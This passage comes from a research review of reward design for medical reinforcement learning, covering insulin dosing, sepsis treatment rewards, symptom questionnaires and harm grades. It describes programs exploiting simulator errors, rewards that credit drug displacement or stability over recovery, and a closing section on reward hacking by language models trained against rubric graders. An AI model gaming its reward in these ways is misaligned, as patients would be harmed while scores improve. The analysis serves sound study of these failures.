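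The Magni risk correlates poorly with time in range because its curve penalises 85 mg/dL more than 200. But time in range is also a proxy, and it treats 181 and 400 mg/dL as equally bad, even though 400 is much worse for the patient. The low correlation therefore shows that the two measures differ, but not which one better reflects harm. The weak correlation with time below range is a bigger problem for the Magni risk, because its main claimed advantage is avoiding low glucose. That correlation may be weak because these users spent only 1.3% of their time below range, so most days had little low glucose to measure.

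The comparison also shows that a measure can correlate well with time in range under ordinary care and still work poorly as a training goal. A reward of 1 inside the target range and 0 outside matches time in range perfectly, by definition. Beolet and colleagues found that this reward gave too little information at high glucose, and programs trained on it sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. At 350 mg/dL, a small improvement earns nothing under that reward, whereas both risk curves reward any drop towards the target.

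How strongly a reward must discourage lows depends on the rest of the system. Fox and colleagues' program controlled all the insulin without knowing about meals, so its reward had to penalize overdoses heavily. Beolet and colleagues used a separate calculator for meal doses and stopped all insulin whenever a low seemed imminent. With those protections, a reward can put more weight on preventing highs, so the two teams' different preferences contradict each other less than they seem to.

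Another useful property of the Kovatchev curve is that it makes a planner cautious when future glucose is uncertain. Yamagata and colleagues made several predictions of future glucose for each possible dose and averaged the risk over them. If two predictions are 70 and 155 mg/dL, the average glucose is a nearly perfect 112, but the average risk is 5.7, so the planner favors a dose with a more certain result. This caution holds where the curve bends upwards. Above about 310 mg/dL, the curve bends slightly downwards, so uncertainty slightly lowers the average risk.

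### A cliff at 39 mg/dL

Sarkar combined the Kovatchev risk with a severe penalty. The reward is −15,000 if the next glucose value is 39 mg/dL or lower, and 10 × (100 − risk) otherwise. This second formula is positive between 20 and 600 mg/dL, so the program gains no reward by ending an ordinary episode early.

The reward is 1,000 for a perfect reading and still 636 at 40 mg/dL. At 39 mg/dL, it drops by more than 15,000, equivalent to 75 minutes of perfect control. If the program cannot predict glucose exactly, this drop makes it keep glucose some distance above the threshold. But the drop does little to distinguish 50 mg/dL from 250, which the Kovatchev curve treats as equally risky.

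The threshold also depends on access to the true glucose, which the simulator provides. The sensor that Fox and colleagues simulated reports only values from 40 to 400 mg/dL. A program that kept learning from such a sensor on a real patient would never receive the penalty, however low the patient's glucose fell.

The penalty did not eliminate extreme glucose levels in Sarkar's reported results. With the trained program, glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600 in 2.8% of adult tests and 4.9% of adolescent tests, compared with 0.35% and zero for a conventional dosing rule that used meal information. Sarkar then trained two language models to imitate the program's doses and explain them in words. The better model's failure rates were 1.6% and 1.5%. But a fixed safety layer checked every dose the models proposed. It capped the insulin still active in the body and blocked extra doses when glucose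 was falling fast, so the improvement may come more from those rules than from the models.

### What a virtual patient can show

Simulation lets researchers test what they could not try on people, such as removing the penalty for a fatal overdose. It can also expose rare failures. One set of Fox and colleagues' programs had no catastrophic lows in more than 12 years of simulated data, then had 20 in the full test of 9,000 ten-day runs. Low average risk was a poor guide to safety. When Fox and colleagues chose the version of each program with the lowest risk in validation, nearly a fifth of test runs still ended in a catastrophic low. Also requiring glucose to stay above 30 mg/dL in validation reduced that share to 0.07%.

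An average can also hide poor results for individual patients. Fox and colleagues' program consistently performed poorly on one virtual adolescent. With the same patient, Yamagata and colleagues' planner let glucose reach an extreme level on every one of its last 30 test days, while a conventional dosing rule avoided extreme levels on two thirds of days.

Good results in a simulator are weaker evidence about people. *Diabetes Technology* warns that they do not guarantee good results in patients, and describes simulation as a way to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. Beolet and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning in a simulator exploits the simulator's errors. They point to an earlier program that gave little background insulin while glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL after a meal. Its simulator always brought glucose back down eventually, so waiting was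 a good strategy there and could leave a real patient high for hours. (The virtual patients are also worse off than real ones in one respect, because they never eat something when their glucose drops.)

Even so, glucose risk indices have several advantages over the other borrowed scales. A sensor supplies the input every few minutes, without a coder or a laboratory. The index penalises both high and low glucose, so a program cannot keep improving its score by pushing glucose lower, as it could if the measure only rewarded reductions. Giving insulin does not itself change the score, whereas starting norepinephrine adds SOFA points. Very low glucose also causes immediate harm directly, so it is hard to improve the true reading without also making the patient safer in the short term.

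The weights are still a judgement, and designers could try to learn them from patients' preferences instead of taking them from a formula. The penalties for high glucose are also less well supported than those for low glucose, because they apply to each reading as it happens, while most of the damage from high glucose builds up over years. A ten-day simulation cannot show whether lowering those readings prevents that damage, which is why doctors ran long trials of intensive glucose lowering.

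## Hospital-record studies of agents rewarded for lower organ failure scores

Programs that treat sepsis learn mostly from hospital records, because researchers have no sepsis simulator as well tested as the one for diabetes. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) describes GYMIC, an attempt at a sepsis simulator that learned from intensive care records how patients respond to fluids and vasopressors. Some treatments appeared only a few times in those records and happened to end well each time, so they always cured patients in the simulator. A program trained in the simulator could earn high rewards by giving every patient these treatments.

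Learning directly from hospital records avoids cures that happen only in a simulation, but researchers can see only what followed the dose a doctor chose, not what would have followed a different dose that the program prefers. This makes a faulty reward harder to detect than in simulated diabetes care, where researchers could watch the virtual patients' glucose.

### The common sepsis reward

For each four-hour step, Raghu and colleagues' 2017 program received

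r = C₀ × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0] + C₁ × (new SOFA − old SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(new lactate − old lactate),

with C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. The last step added 15 if the patient survived intensive care and subtracted 15 if not.

Suppose a doctor starts a low dose of norepinephrine for a patient with low blood pressure. The drug rule raises SOFA from 8 to 10, and lactate falls from 3.0 to 2.5 mmol/L as blood flow improves. The reward for the step is

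−0.125 × 2 − 2 × tanh(−0.5) = −0.25 + 0.92 = 0.67.

The lactate term outweighs the penalty for using the drug, as it would for any fall in lactate above about 0.13 mmol/L. If lactate takes longer than four hours to respond, the program loses 0.25 on that step and has to learn from later steps that the drug helped.

Raghu and colleagues included C₀ to penalise high SOFA scores as well as rising ones. But the penalty for an unchanged score is 0.025 whether the score is 1 or 20. A score that moves from 9 to 10 and back incurs no net penalty before discounting, while one that stays at 9 for the same two steps incurs a penalty of 0.05. These amounts are tiny beside the 30-point gap between the rewards for survival and death, so the flaw probably has little effect on treatment.

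Other researchers have reused the constants unchanged, including Lin, Zhang and colleagues in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (2023). *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) lists the same values, but its printed formula uses C₂ for both the SOFA and lactate terms, which would make the penalty per SOFA point 2 instead of 0.125. As printed, the formula in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* subtracts the new lactate value from itself, so the lactate term is always zero. Both are probably misprints, like those in the glucose formulas.

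The best-known sepsis program, the AI Clinician of Komorowski and colleagues (2018), did not use SOFA in its reward. According to *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, the reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. A program cannot raise that reward by switching to a drug that SOFA leaves out. But it gets only one signal per patient, and the signal is noisy, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment.

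Raghu and colleagues' program mostly used vasopressors sparingly, as doctors did. But when patients had SOFA scores above 15, doctors often gave high doses and the program rarely did. A reward that subtracts points for vasopressors could produce this pattern, but *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) reports the same undertreatment of the sickest patients with a reward based on the predicted risk of death, a prediction that used SOFA as one of many inputs. Raghu and colleagues attribute the undertreatment to the small number of records from such patients, which would explain both results.

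### Estimating a policy's value from records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a treatment rule would have performed, using records of patients whom doctors treated by their own judgement. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new rule would have chosen:

wᵢ = product over all steps of π(action | state) / b(action | state)

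estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here π is the new rule's probability of choosing the recorded action, b is the doctors' probability, and Gᵢ is patient i's return.

Suppose the new rule picks a single action at each decision, and doctors pick the same action half the time. After three decisions, one patient in eight has a record that matches the rule. That patient is counted eight times, and the others get zero weight. After 18 decisions, only one patient in 262,144 still matches, and Raghu and colleagues had 17,898 patients. They combined importance sampling with a learned model of patients' returns, but their estimate relied mostly on that model wherever the program and the doctors disagreed. Their program scored higher than the doctors, but they warned that the estimate might be unreliable.

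More data would fix that problem, but it would not reveal a bad reward, because Gᵢ is the sum of the same rewards that the program learned to maximise. In the earlier example of a cosmetic treatment, a perfect evaluation would show a higher proxy reward for the program than for ordinary care, even though patients' health got worse. Finding the fault requires scoring the policy by a measure outside the reward, such as deaths.

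Lin and colleagues compared the doses doctors gave with the doses their program recommended. Among patients who received exactly the recommended dose, 11.6% died, compared with 15.7% in the database as a whole. Mortality rose with the difference between the two doses.

This pattern can appear even if the doses have no effect on mortality. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill, of whom 5% die, and 200 are severely ill, of whom 40% die. The program's recommendation matches the doctors' treatment for all the mildly ill patients, who are given nothing, but for only a fifth of the severely ill ones. Mortality is then 6.7% among patients whose treatment matched and 40% among those whose treatment did not, because nearly all the matching patients are mildly ill. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this kind of confounding.

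Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used records of 25,370 intensive care stays to train one program for each of several rewards, with the same algorithm. They measured how far each patient's treatment departed from each program's recommendations. They chose this over off-policy evaluation because programs trained on different rewards have no common unit of value. They adjusted for age, prior illness, SOFA, lactate and other signs of severity at the start.

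Each standard deviation of departure was associated with about 65% higher odds of death, both for the program rewarded only for survival and for the one rewarded for SOFA, lactate and survival. Adding SOFA and lactate made no visible difference. Tan and colleagues also calculated the total reward each recorded patient would have earned and correlated it with outcomes.

| Reward | Correlation with death | With days free of organ support | With vasopressor use |
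|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Learned from discharge summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.30 |

The rewards in the first two rows correlate strongly with death largely because both include survival. The weaker correlation with organ support is more surprising, because SOFA is supposed to add information about the organs. These figures come from patients treated by doctors, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital followed any of the programs.

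### Vasopressin and the OVISS study

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA*, used a mixed reward to train a program that chose every hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already on norepinephrine. They trained it on 3,608 patients with septic shock at five California hospitals. The main test used records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

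The reward combined death, lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website for intensive care doctors, lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Death | −20 |
| SOFA falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure returns to 65 mmHg or more over the next four hours | +1 |
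| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

The review points out that, on survival time and death alone, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44. The point given for each hour survived also favours slow recovery. Each patient's record ended after 12 hours off norepinephrine, on leaving intensive care, or at 120 hours. A record that ends in recovery after 30 hours therefore earns 30 hourly points, while one that runs for the full 120 hours earns 120. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 26 and 70, a difference that the points for improvement would have to make up.

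The program recommended vasopressin far more often than doctors used it. These are the figures for the 10,217 patients, with medians for the state of the patient when vasopressin started:

| | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

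When doctors' decisions matched the program's, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). They also had about half the odds of needing dialysis, but the same odds of needing a ventilator. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. Patients whose treatment matched those rules had higher odds of death, so the program's result doesn't seem to come from a general advantage of using a fixed rule.

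This is stronger evidence than a high value under the program's own reward because it counts deaths separately. But it is still an association, and a factor missing from the records could explain it if it made both a departure from the rule and death about 46% more likely. For example, the records lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it. When the researchers added information about hospitals and intensive care units to the Pittsburgh data, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

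The result also depended on the reward design and the time step. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no statistically significant association with mortality when they weighted the reward's components equally, or when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 gave an odds ratio of 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). These results don't rule out a benefit, but they make the original odds ratio of 0.81 less convincing. The Bottom Line calls the reward's point values seemingly arbitrary, and a doctor has no obvious reason to give SOFA three points rather than one.

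### Credit for replacing norepinephrine

One possible reason for the 87% is that the agent is rewarded for replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin. It earns a point directly for a lower norepinephrine dose, and may earn more through a lower SOFA score. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the original 1996 version of SOFA, which omits vasopressin. If their software followed that version, adding vasopressin and cutting norepinephrine from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower SOFA by a point, even if the patient's circulation had not improved.

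The change would then earn four points, a fifth of the penalty for death. It could earn much more if the software compared each hour's values with those several hours later. A single lasting fall in SOFA would then count in up to six successive hours, earning 18 points, and the fall in norepinephrine would count in up to four, earning another four points. The total of 22 would exceed the penalty for death, though the agent also loses future hourly points when a patient dies. The Bottom Line raises the same concern about double counting.

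This explanation is an inference from the scoring rules. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test whether displacement accounts for the program's preference, but some of their results bear on it. They estimated the program's advantage over the doctors on each component of the reward:

| Component | Estimated advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine dose | 35 | 26 to 49 |
| Blood pressure | 32 | 29 to 36 |
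| Death | 29 | 27 to 34 |
| SOFA | 28 | 21 to 37 |
| Lactate | 25 | 22 to 27 |

Norepinephrine has the largest advantage, as expected under the displacement explanation, but its interval overlaps all the others. The advantages on death and lactate are nearly as large, and neither measure is calculated from drug doses. If the program had gained only by moving patients from a counted drug to an uncounted one, its advantages on these two measures should have been small. But the estimates are uncertain. In the 628 California patients held back for testing, the overall advantage was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129.

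Using less norepinephrine can also be a real benefit, since high doses may disturb the heart's rhythm or reduce the blood supply to the heart muscle. Patients in septic shock often have too little of their own vasopressin, so giving it may correct a deficiency. Vasopressin may also raise the filtering pressure in the kidneys, which would fit the lower use of dialysis. A designer could reasonably reward a lower norepinephrine dose for these reasons, but SOFA can count the same change again as a recovery of the circulation.

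Randomised trials give less support to the program's advice. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, notes that the two largest trials of vasopressin, VASST and VANISH, found no survival benefit. A meta-analysis also found none. Yet vasopressin reduced the need for norepinephrine in both trials, so a lower norepinephrine dose was a poor guide to survival, at least for the way doctors gave vasopressin there.

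The trials did not test the program's individual timing, so they don't refute it. Patients with less severe shock in VASST may have done better on vasopressin, although the difference between the severity groups was not statistically significant. ESICM also cites a 2023 study of hospital records, in which starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose below 0.25 was associated with lower mortality than starting later. The commentary praises OVISS and describes its results as consistent with that study. However, both studies used hospital records, and doctors may have started vasopressin early for reasons they didn't record.

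A more direct test would be to retrain the program with both the norepinephrine term and SOFA's circulation component removed from the reward, then see how many patients it would put on vasopressin. A large drop from 87% would suggest that the credit for displacing norepinephrine had driven much of the original advice. The equal-weight analysis cannot test this, because it reduces SOFA's share of the points but increases norepinephrine's. Switching to SOFA-2, which counts vasopressin, would also change the incentive.

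Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their rule on new patients, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings before expanding its use nationally.

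### SOFA rewards in the medR study

*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compared a SOFA-only reward with several alternatives on records of 7,501 sepsis patients. The alternatives included survival alone, a hand-made composite of intermediate and survival rewards, and rewards written by language models. In the paper's own method, medR, a language model writes a function that rewards movement towards healthy readings, gives less weight to old measurements and penalises higher drug doses.

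They plotted patients' total SOFA reward against mortality and found a poor match. Rewarding changes in SOFA would tend to produce this result because a patient who stays at 4 and one who stays at 14 both have a total change of zero, although their risks of death are very different.

A reward can still be useful for choosing treatment even if it tracks mortality poorly across patients. The program cannot change how ill patients are when they arrive, so it needs a reward that rises when treatment makes a given patient safer, not one that ranks patients by initial risk. Xu and colleagues' plot shows only how well SOFA predicts mortality.

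To compare the trained programs, they used weighted importance sampling with a common reward written by DeepSeek-R1, a language model that had played no part in training. For sepsis, the estimated values were:

| Reward used in training | Estimated value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' treatment) | −54.5 | −55.5 to −53.5 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −46.5 to −44.0 |
| Hand-made composite | −17.7 | −18.9 to −16.6 |
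| SOFA only | −13.1 | −14.0 to −12.2 |
| medR, best version | −12.4 | −13.1 to −11.6 |

The SOFA-only program scored close to the best one, and their intervals overlap. It also matched doctors' choices for surviving patients about as often as medR did (27.5% of steps versus 27.7%). These results weaken the case that SOFA alone makes a poor training reward for sepsis. Scoring every program with a common reward avoids judging each by its own goal, but that reward is also a proxy, and a high score on it does not establish that patients would live longer.

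Xu and colleagues argue that hand-made composites have a more serious problem, which is that a program can collect bonuses for stability by keeping a patient safe without helping the patient recover. They call this reward hacking. Their evidence comes from scores they devised for judging reward functions. Composites did well on the survival score but badly on the efficiency score, which measures improvement relative to the amount of treatment.

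Those scores compare rewards with the records of patients doctors had treated. They can show that a reward favours stable patients over improving ones, but not that a trained program kept patients stable. Xu and colleagues also point to low estimated values for the composites in two other tasks. For ventilator settings, the composite scored −24.3 and medR's best version −18.4, a clear gap. For dialysis, the scores were −35.6 and −34.7, with intervals more than 30 points wide. The charge is plausible, but these results don't demonstrate it. It also doesn't fit the SOFA part of Raghu and colleagues' formula, which subtracts 0.025 when a score above zero stays the same.

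The survival score that Xu and colleagues used to judge rewards has a similar fault, at least as printed. It gives each patient 1 for surviving, plus the share of time during which SOFA stays close to its value on admission. A survivor who stays at 10 throughout gets 2, while a survivor whose score quickly drops from 10 to 3 gets little more than 1, about the same as a patient who stays at 10 and then dies. The text describes the score as a measure of *increases* in SOFA, so the formula may contain an error. If the software used the printed version, the score favoured rewards that encourage stability without recovery.

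medR's own sample reward for sepsis includes SOFA, along with lactate, blood pressure, heart rate, urine output and a measure of blood acidity. The comparison therefore shows only that a reward combining SOFA with other measurements and a dose penalty scored slightly better than SOFA alone on the chosen metric.

### Small design changes and different treatments

The sensitivity of OVISS to its weights and time step is part of a wider pattern. Lu and colleagues at MIT, IBM and Harvard started with a sepsis program, trained on 7,956 patients, that used one-hour steps, included past treatment in the patient's state and rewarded a fall in the predicted risk of death. They then changed these choices to others that researchers could easily defend.

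| Change | Effect on the program's advice |
|---|---|
| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors recommended 40% more often |
| Past treatment left out | About 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid |
| Reward for survival time and final SOFA | More frequent high doses of fluid |
| New random starting values | Different vasopressor doses, with similar estimated value |

The program trained without data on past treatment recommended a vasopressor at every step, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. They suggest that it could not learn the danger of accumulating doses because its inputs left out what the patient had already received. Raghu and colleagues' program also lacked that information. The choice of inputs can therefore lead a program to make dangerous recommendations even when the reward is sound.

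The long-term reward had its own weight for survival time relative to SOFA at the end of the stay. Changing this weight altered the program's advice considerably. At one setting, the program recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. Results from the long-term rewards also varied more between training runs, which is a practical reason to use short-term proxies.

Xu and colleagues cite work by Roggeveen and colleagues (2024) for the finding that small changes in reward weights can change a policy profoundly. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model* makes this choice explicit by multiplying the whole intermediate reward by an adjustable weight w:

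total reward = w × intermediate reward + Z × final reward,

where Z scales the final reward.

With Raghu and colleagues' constants, raising such a weight by a quarter can reverse a decision. Suppose a drug raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, which adds 0.3 to the reward, but also raises the SOFA score by two points, which subtracts 0.25 when w is 1. Giving the drug then has a net value of 0.05. If w is 1.25 instead, the SOFA penalty is 0.31, and the program should withhold the same drug from the same patient.

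The runs with different starting values used the same data and reward but recommended different vasopressor doses. Their estimated values were similar, so off-policy evaluation gave no good reason to choose one program over another. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for specific recommendations that hold across many reasonable designs, then having clinicians judge them and epidemiologists estimate their effects with more stable methods. Early vasopressin would be a good candidate to check this way, with different reward weights and time steps.

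## Symptom questionnaires and harm grades in training language models

A chatbot usually has only what a person types, unlike a sepsis program, which works from blood tests and drug charts. The harm scales used to train language models are therefore mostly symptom questionnaires and grades for how badly an error could hurt a patient.

| Instrument | Who fills it in | Period | Decision it serves |
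|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | The patient | Past two weeks | Whether to assess someone for depression, and whether treatment is working |
| Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) | Usually an interviewer, from the person's answers | Past month, for suicidal thoughts in the screening version | How urgently someone needs help |
| NCC MERP index | Staff who report or review a medication error | One incident | How to record errors and which to prevent first |

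The C-SSRS classes suicide risk by the severity of suicidal thoughts, intent and past attempts. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) uses it to test language models. According to *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration considers the C-SSRS the gold standard for assessing suicide risk in clinical trials. The NCC MERP index, created by a US council on medication errors, has nine categories, from circumstances that could cause an error to an error that may have contributed to a death.

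### What one point on the PHQ-9 buys

The PHQ-9 rates nine symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) and adds the scores. Item 3 covers sleep, and item 9 covers thoughts of self-harm or being better off dead. The two items count equally toward the total, so a reward based on the total treats a one-point change in item 3 the same as a one-point change in item 9.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
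| Poor sleep | 3 | 1 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0 | 1 |
| Other seven symptoms | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

This person has started to think about suicide, and the program has earned a point. Someone whose only symptom is suicidal thoughts nearly every day scores 3, which is below the mild band. Someone with poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite and poor concentration nearly every day scores 12, above the usual screening threshold of 10. A clinician can look at item 9 separately, but a program that receives only the total cannot. The PHQ-8, a common shorter version, drops item 9 altogether. (Equal weighting is a separate fault from the unequal steps of an ordinal scale.)

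The PHQ-9 asks about symptoms over the past two weeks. If a person fills it in before and after a half-hour chat, both sets of answers cover nearly the same period, so honest answers should barely change. A reward computed after each chat would mostly reflect the person's passing mood or what they had decided to say.

### Systems trained on a score

As of late 2026, no published system seems to reward a language model for lowering someone's PHQ-9 or C-SSRS score. The closest trained systems either use a questionnaire differently or score something else.

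Cenacchi, Richards and Cao (2025), in *Learning When to Ask*, trained a simulated robot interviewer on 276 virtual patients built from recorded interviews. The interviewer asked the PHQ-8 questions and a set about post-traumatic stress, and its reward was

R = α × gain in accuracy + γ × sensitivity + ρ × rapport,

where sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies. Lower symptom scores earn nothing here, so the interviewer has no reason to talk anyone's symptoms down. Its temptation is to call everyone ill, which would make sensitivity perfect, and the accuracy term has to counteract that.

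Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, scored the therapist instead of the patient. They trained a small language model to conduct ten-turn sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients. A second model graded nine skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, each from 0 to 6, and checked for four safety failures, including failure to address a crisis:

R = (sum of skill grades) / 6 − 0.1 × (number of safety failures).

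One skill point adds 0.167 to the reward, so handling homework one point better more than offsets the penalty for ignoring a suicidal patient. Even so, both skill and safety improved with training. Clinicians rated 20 sessions per condition without knowing which model had produced them, and in their ratings the average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1, while the rate of crisis failures fell from 0.5 to 0.2. When the researchers removed the penalty, the average rate of safety failures, as graded by the second model, was 0.43 instead of 0.13. A small penalty can evidently be enough when responding to a crisis lowers the skill score only slightly. The weights would matter more if responding to a crisis conflicted with earning skill points.

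In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) set much heavier penalties when training a Google model to interview simulated psychiatric patients. They based the score on a 28-item clinical rubric, worth up to 3 points, that covered matters such as diagnosis, rapport and safety planning. The model lost 2 points for missing a warning sign of acute danger and 1.5 for underrating the urgency. If it did both, only the larger penalty applied, to avoid counting related failures twice. A model that had missed the warning sign could therefore lose further points for underrating the urgency only through the rubric.

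Thirty-two psychiatrists then played patients for the trained model and the original one. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which model was which, gave the trained model the higher score in 76.7% of 60 matched pairs. In 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the share in which the model underrated an emergency fell from 30.5% to 12.9%.

*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) provides the most direct test of severity as a training target. It trained two versions of a diagnostic model to choose which questions to ask. One version treated all diagnostic errors alike, while the other weighted them by severity. Severity weighting raised accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1% and cut the rate of high-severity errors from 6.9% to 4.4%, and the model asked slightly fewer questions. Each figure comes from a single matched training run, but the results support including severity in the objective.

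### A safeguard corrected by the PHQ-9

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires both to test chatbots and to correct a safeguard. GPT-4o simulated users with depression, delusions or psychosis, who talked to four characters on the companion service Character.AI. Each user filled in a questionnaire before and after a ten-round conversation. Among the depressed users, PHQ-9 scores rose in 34% of conversations in one chat style and 45% in the other. With one character, a domineering chief executive, scores rose by at least five points, the usual threshold for a meaningful change, in 29.2% of conversations in the second style.

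The safeguard reads the conversation every three turns and advises the character how to reply. If a user's PHQ-9 score rises by three points or more, a language model looks for the cause in the transcript, and the system revises the safeguard's instructions. The character itself is not trained with reinforcement learning.

With the safeguard on but before any correction using the PHQ-9, rises of five points or more fell from 9.4% to zero for the chief executive and from 4.2% to zero for a second character. Rises of more than three points still occurred in 8.3% of conversations with the chief executive, and one round of correction eliminated them.

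These numbers are uncertain. Qiu and colleagues elsewhere give starting rates of 29.2% and 8.3% for the same two characters. The first experiment had 24 conversations per character and style, and if the second had as many, 4.2% is one conversation. A true rate of 10% would produce no cases in 24 conversations about 8% of the time.

It is also unclear what the second questionnaire measured. GPT-4o answered it with the chat history as a key input, and had no sleep or appetite to report for the two weeks the PHQ-9 covers. Its score is probably best read as a language model's rating of the conversation in the format of a clinical scale. That rating can be a useful warning signal, but the studies that validated the PHQ-9 in patients don't support this use.

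### Grades used only for evaluation

Researchers have mostly used harm grades for medical errors to test language models. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants errors in records of clinical tasks and sorts the errors into four harm levels, using rules informed by the NCC MERP categories. A tenfold overdose gets the highest level and a tenfold underdose the next highest. These levels reflect the harm an error could have caused, whereas the NCC MERP index mainly records what the error did to a patient. Clinicians have not reviewed the benchmark's levels.

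*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades advice to patients from 0 to 5. Telling someone to stop their insulin gets a 5, while suggesting a saline rinse gets a 1. The overall grade is the highest one present, because adding ordinal grades would make no sense. The evaluation reports the number of risk types separately. This is sensible for evaluation, but if the highest grade alone were used as a reward, further errors of equal or lesser severity would add no penalty.

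In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded wrong suggestions that a model might repeat, using World Health Organization classes that range from no harm to death. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) also counts what a model fails to recommend. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most were omissions. A reward that penalised only harmful advice would give a perfect score to a model that recommended nothing, even though doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

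### When a language model plays the patient

*The Average Patient* (2026) asked 17 language models to fill in the PHQ-9 as patients of a stated severity, and compared their answers with those of 41,714 US adults. The models' scores were too high for most of the labels:

| Stated severity | PHQ-9 band | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
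| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The models' answers were also too alike. Among responses with totals from 15 to 24, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, while only about half of real people with the same totals did. Two real people's responses differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two responses from the same model.

People faking an injury matched the answers of injured people more closely than models did. In a study of post-traumatic symptoms, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as students with real injuries and the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37.

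A program trained on such patients would rarely need to find out which symptoms someone doesn't have. Its training would probably also include few patients whose sleep improves as suicidal thoughts begin, the case in which the PHQ-9 total is most misleading. Both points are inferences from the answer patterns, since *The Average Patient* did not train a therapist on these patients.

Better simulators help. When researchers gave a model a real person's symptom profile to put into words, half to two thirds of the missing variation returned. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), experienced clinicians' ratings closely matched the profiles behind the virtual patients, though vivid descriptions may have led them to round scores up. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that a simulator's design can matter more than the capability of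 its underlying model.

Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, modelled how symptoms affect one another in simulated patients. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid a subject until trust develops. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees rated these patients as more authentic than those from rival simulators.

Even a simulator that works for training can give a wrong estimate of how much the model has improved. Schmidgall and colleagues had the same automatic grader score interviews with simulated patients and with psychiatrists playing the same roles. Training raised the score by 0.34 with the simulated patients and 0.21 with the psychiatrists. The gains on individual cases hardly correlated between the two settings (0.14), so results from the simulator were poor evidence of which cases the model handled better with the psychiatrists.

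### When the grader is the weak point

A realistic patient does not help if the grader misreads the conversation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts to mention. One model graded the answers during training, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

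Such a rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain. It does not measure anyone's injury or illness, so it is not a clinical harm scale. The study is still relevant to harm scales because a language model that assigns harm grades must also read a text, decide which written criteria apply and produce a number for training to optimize.

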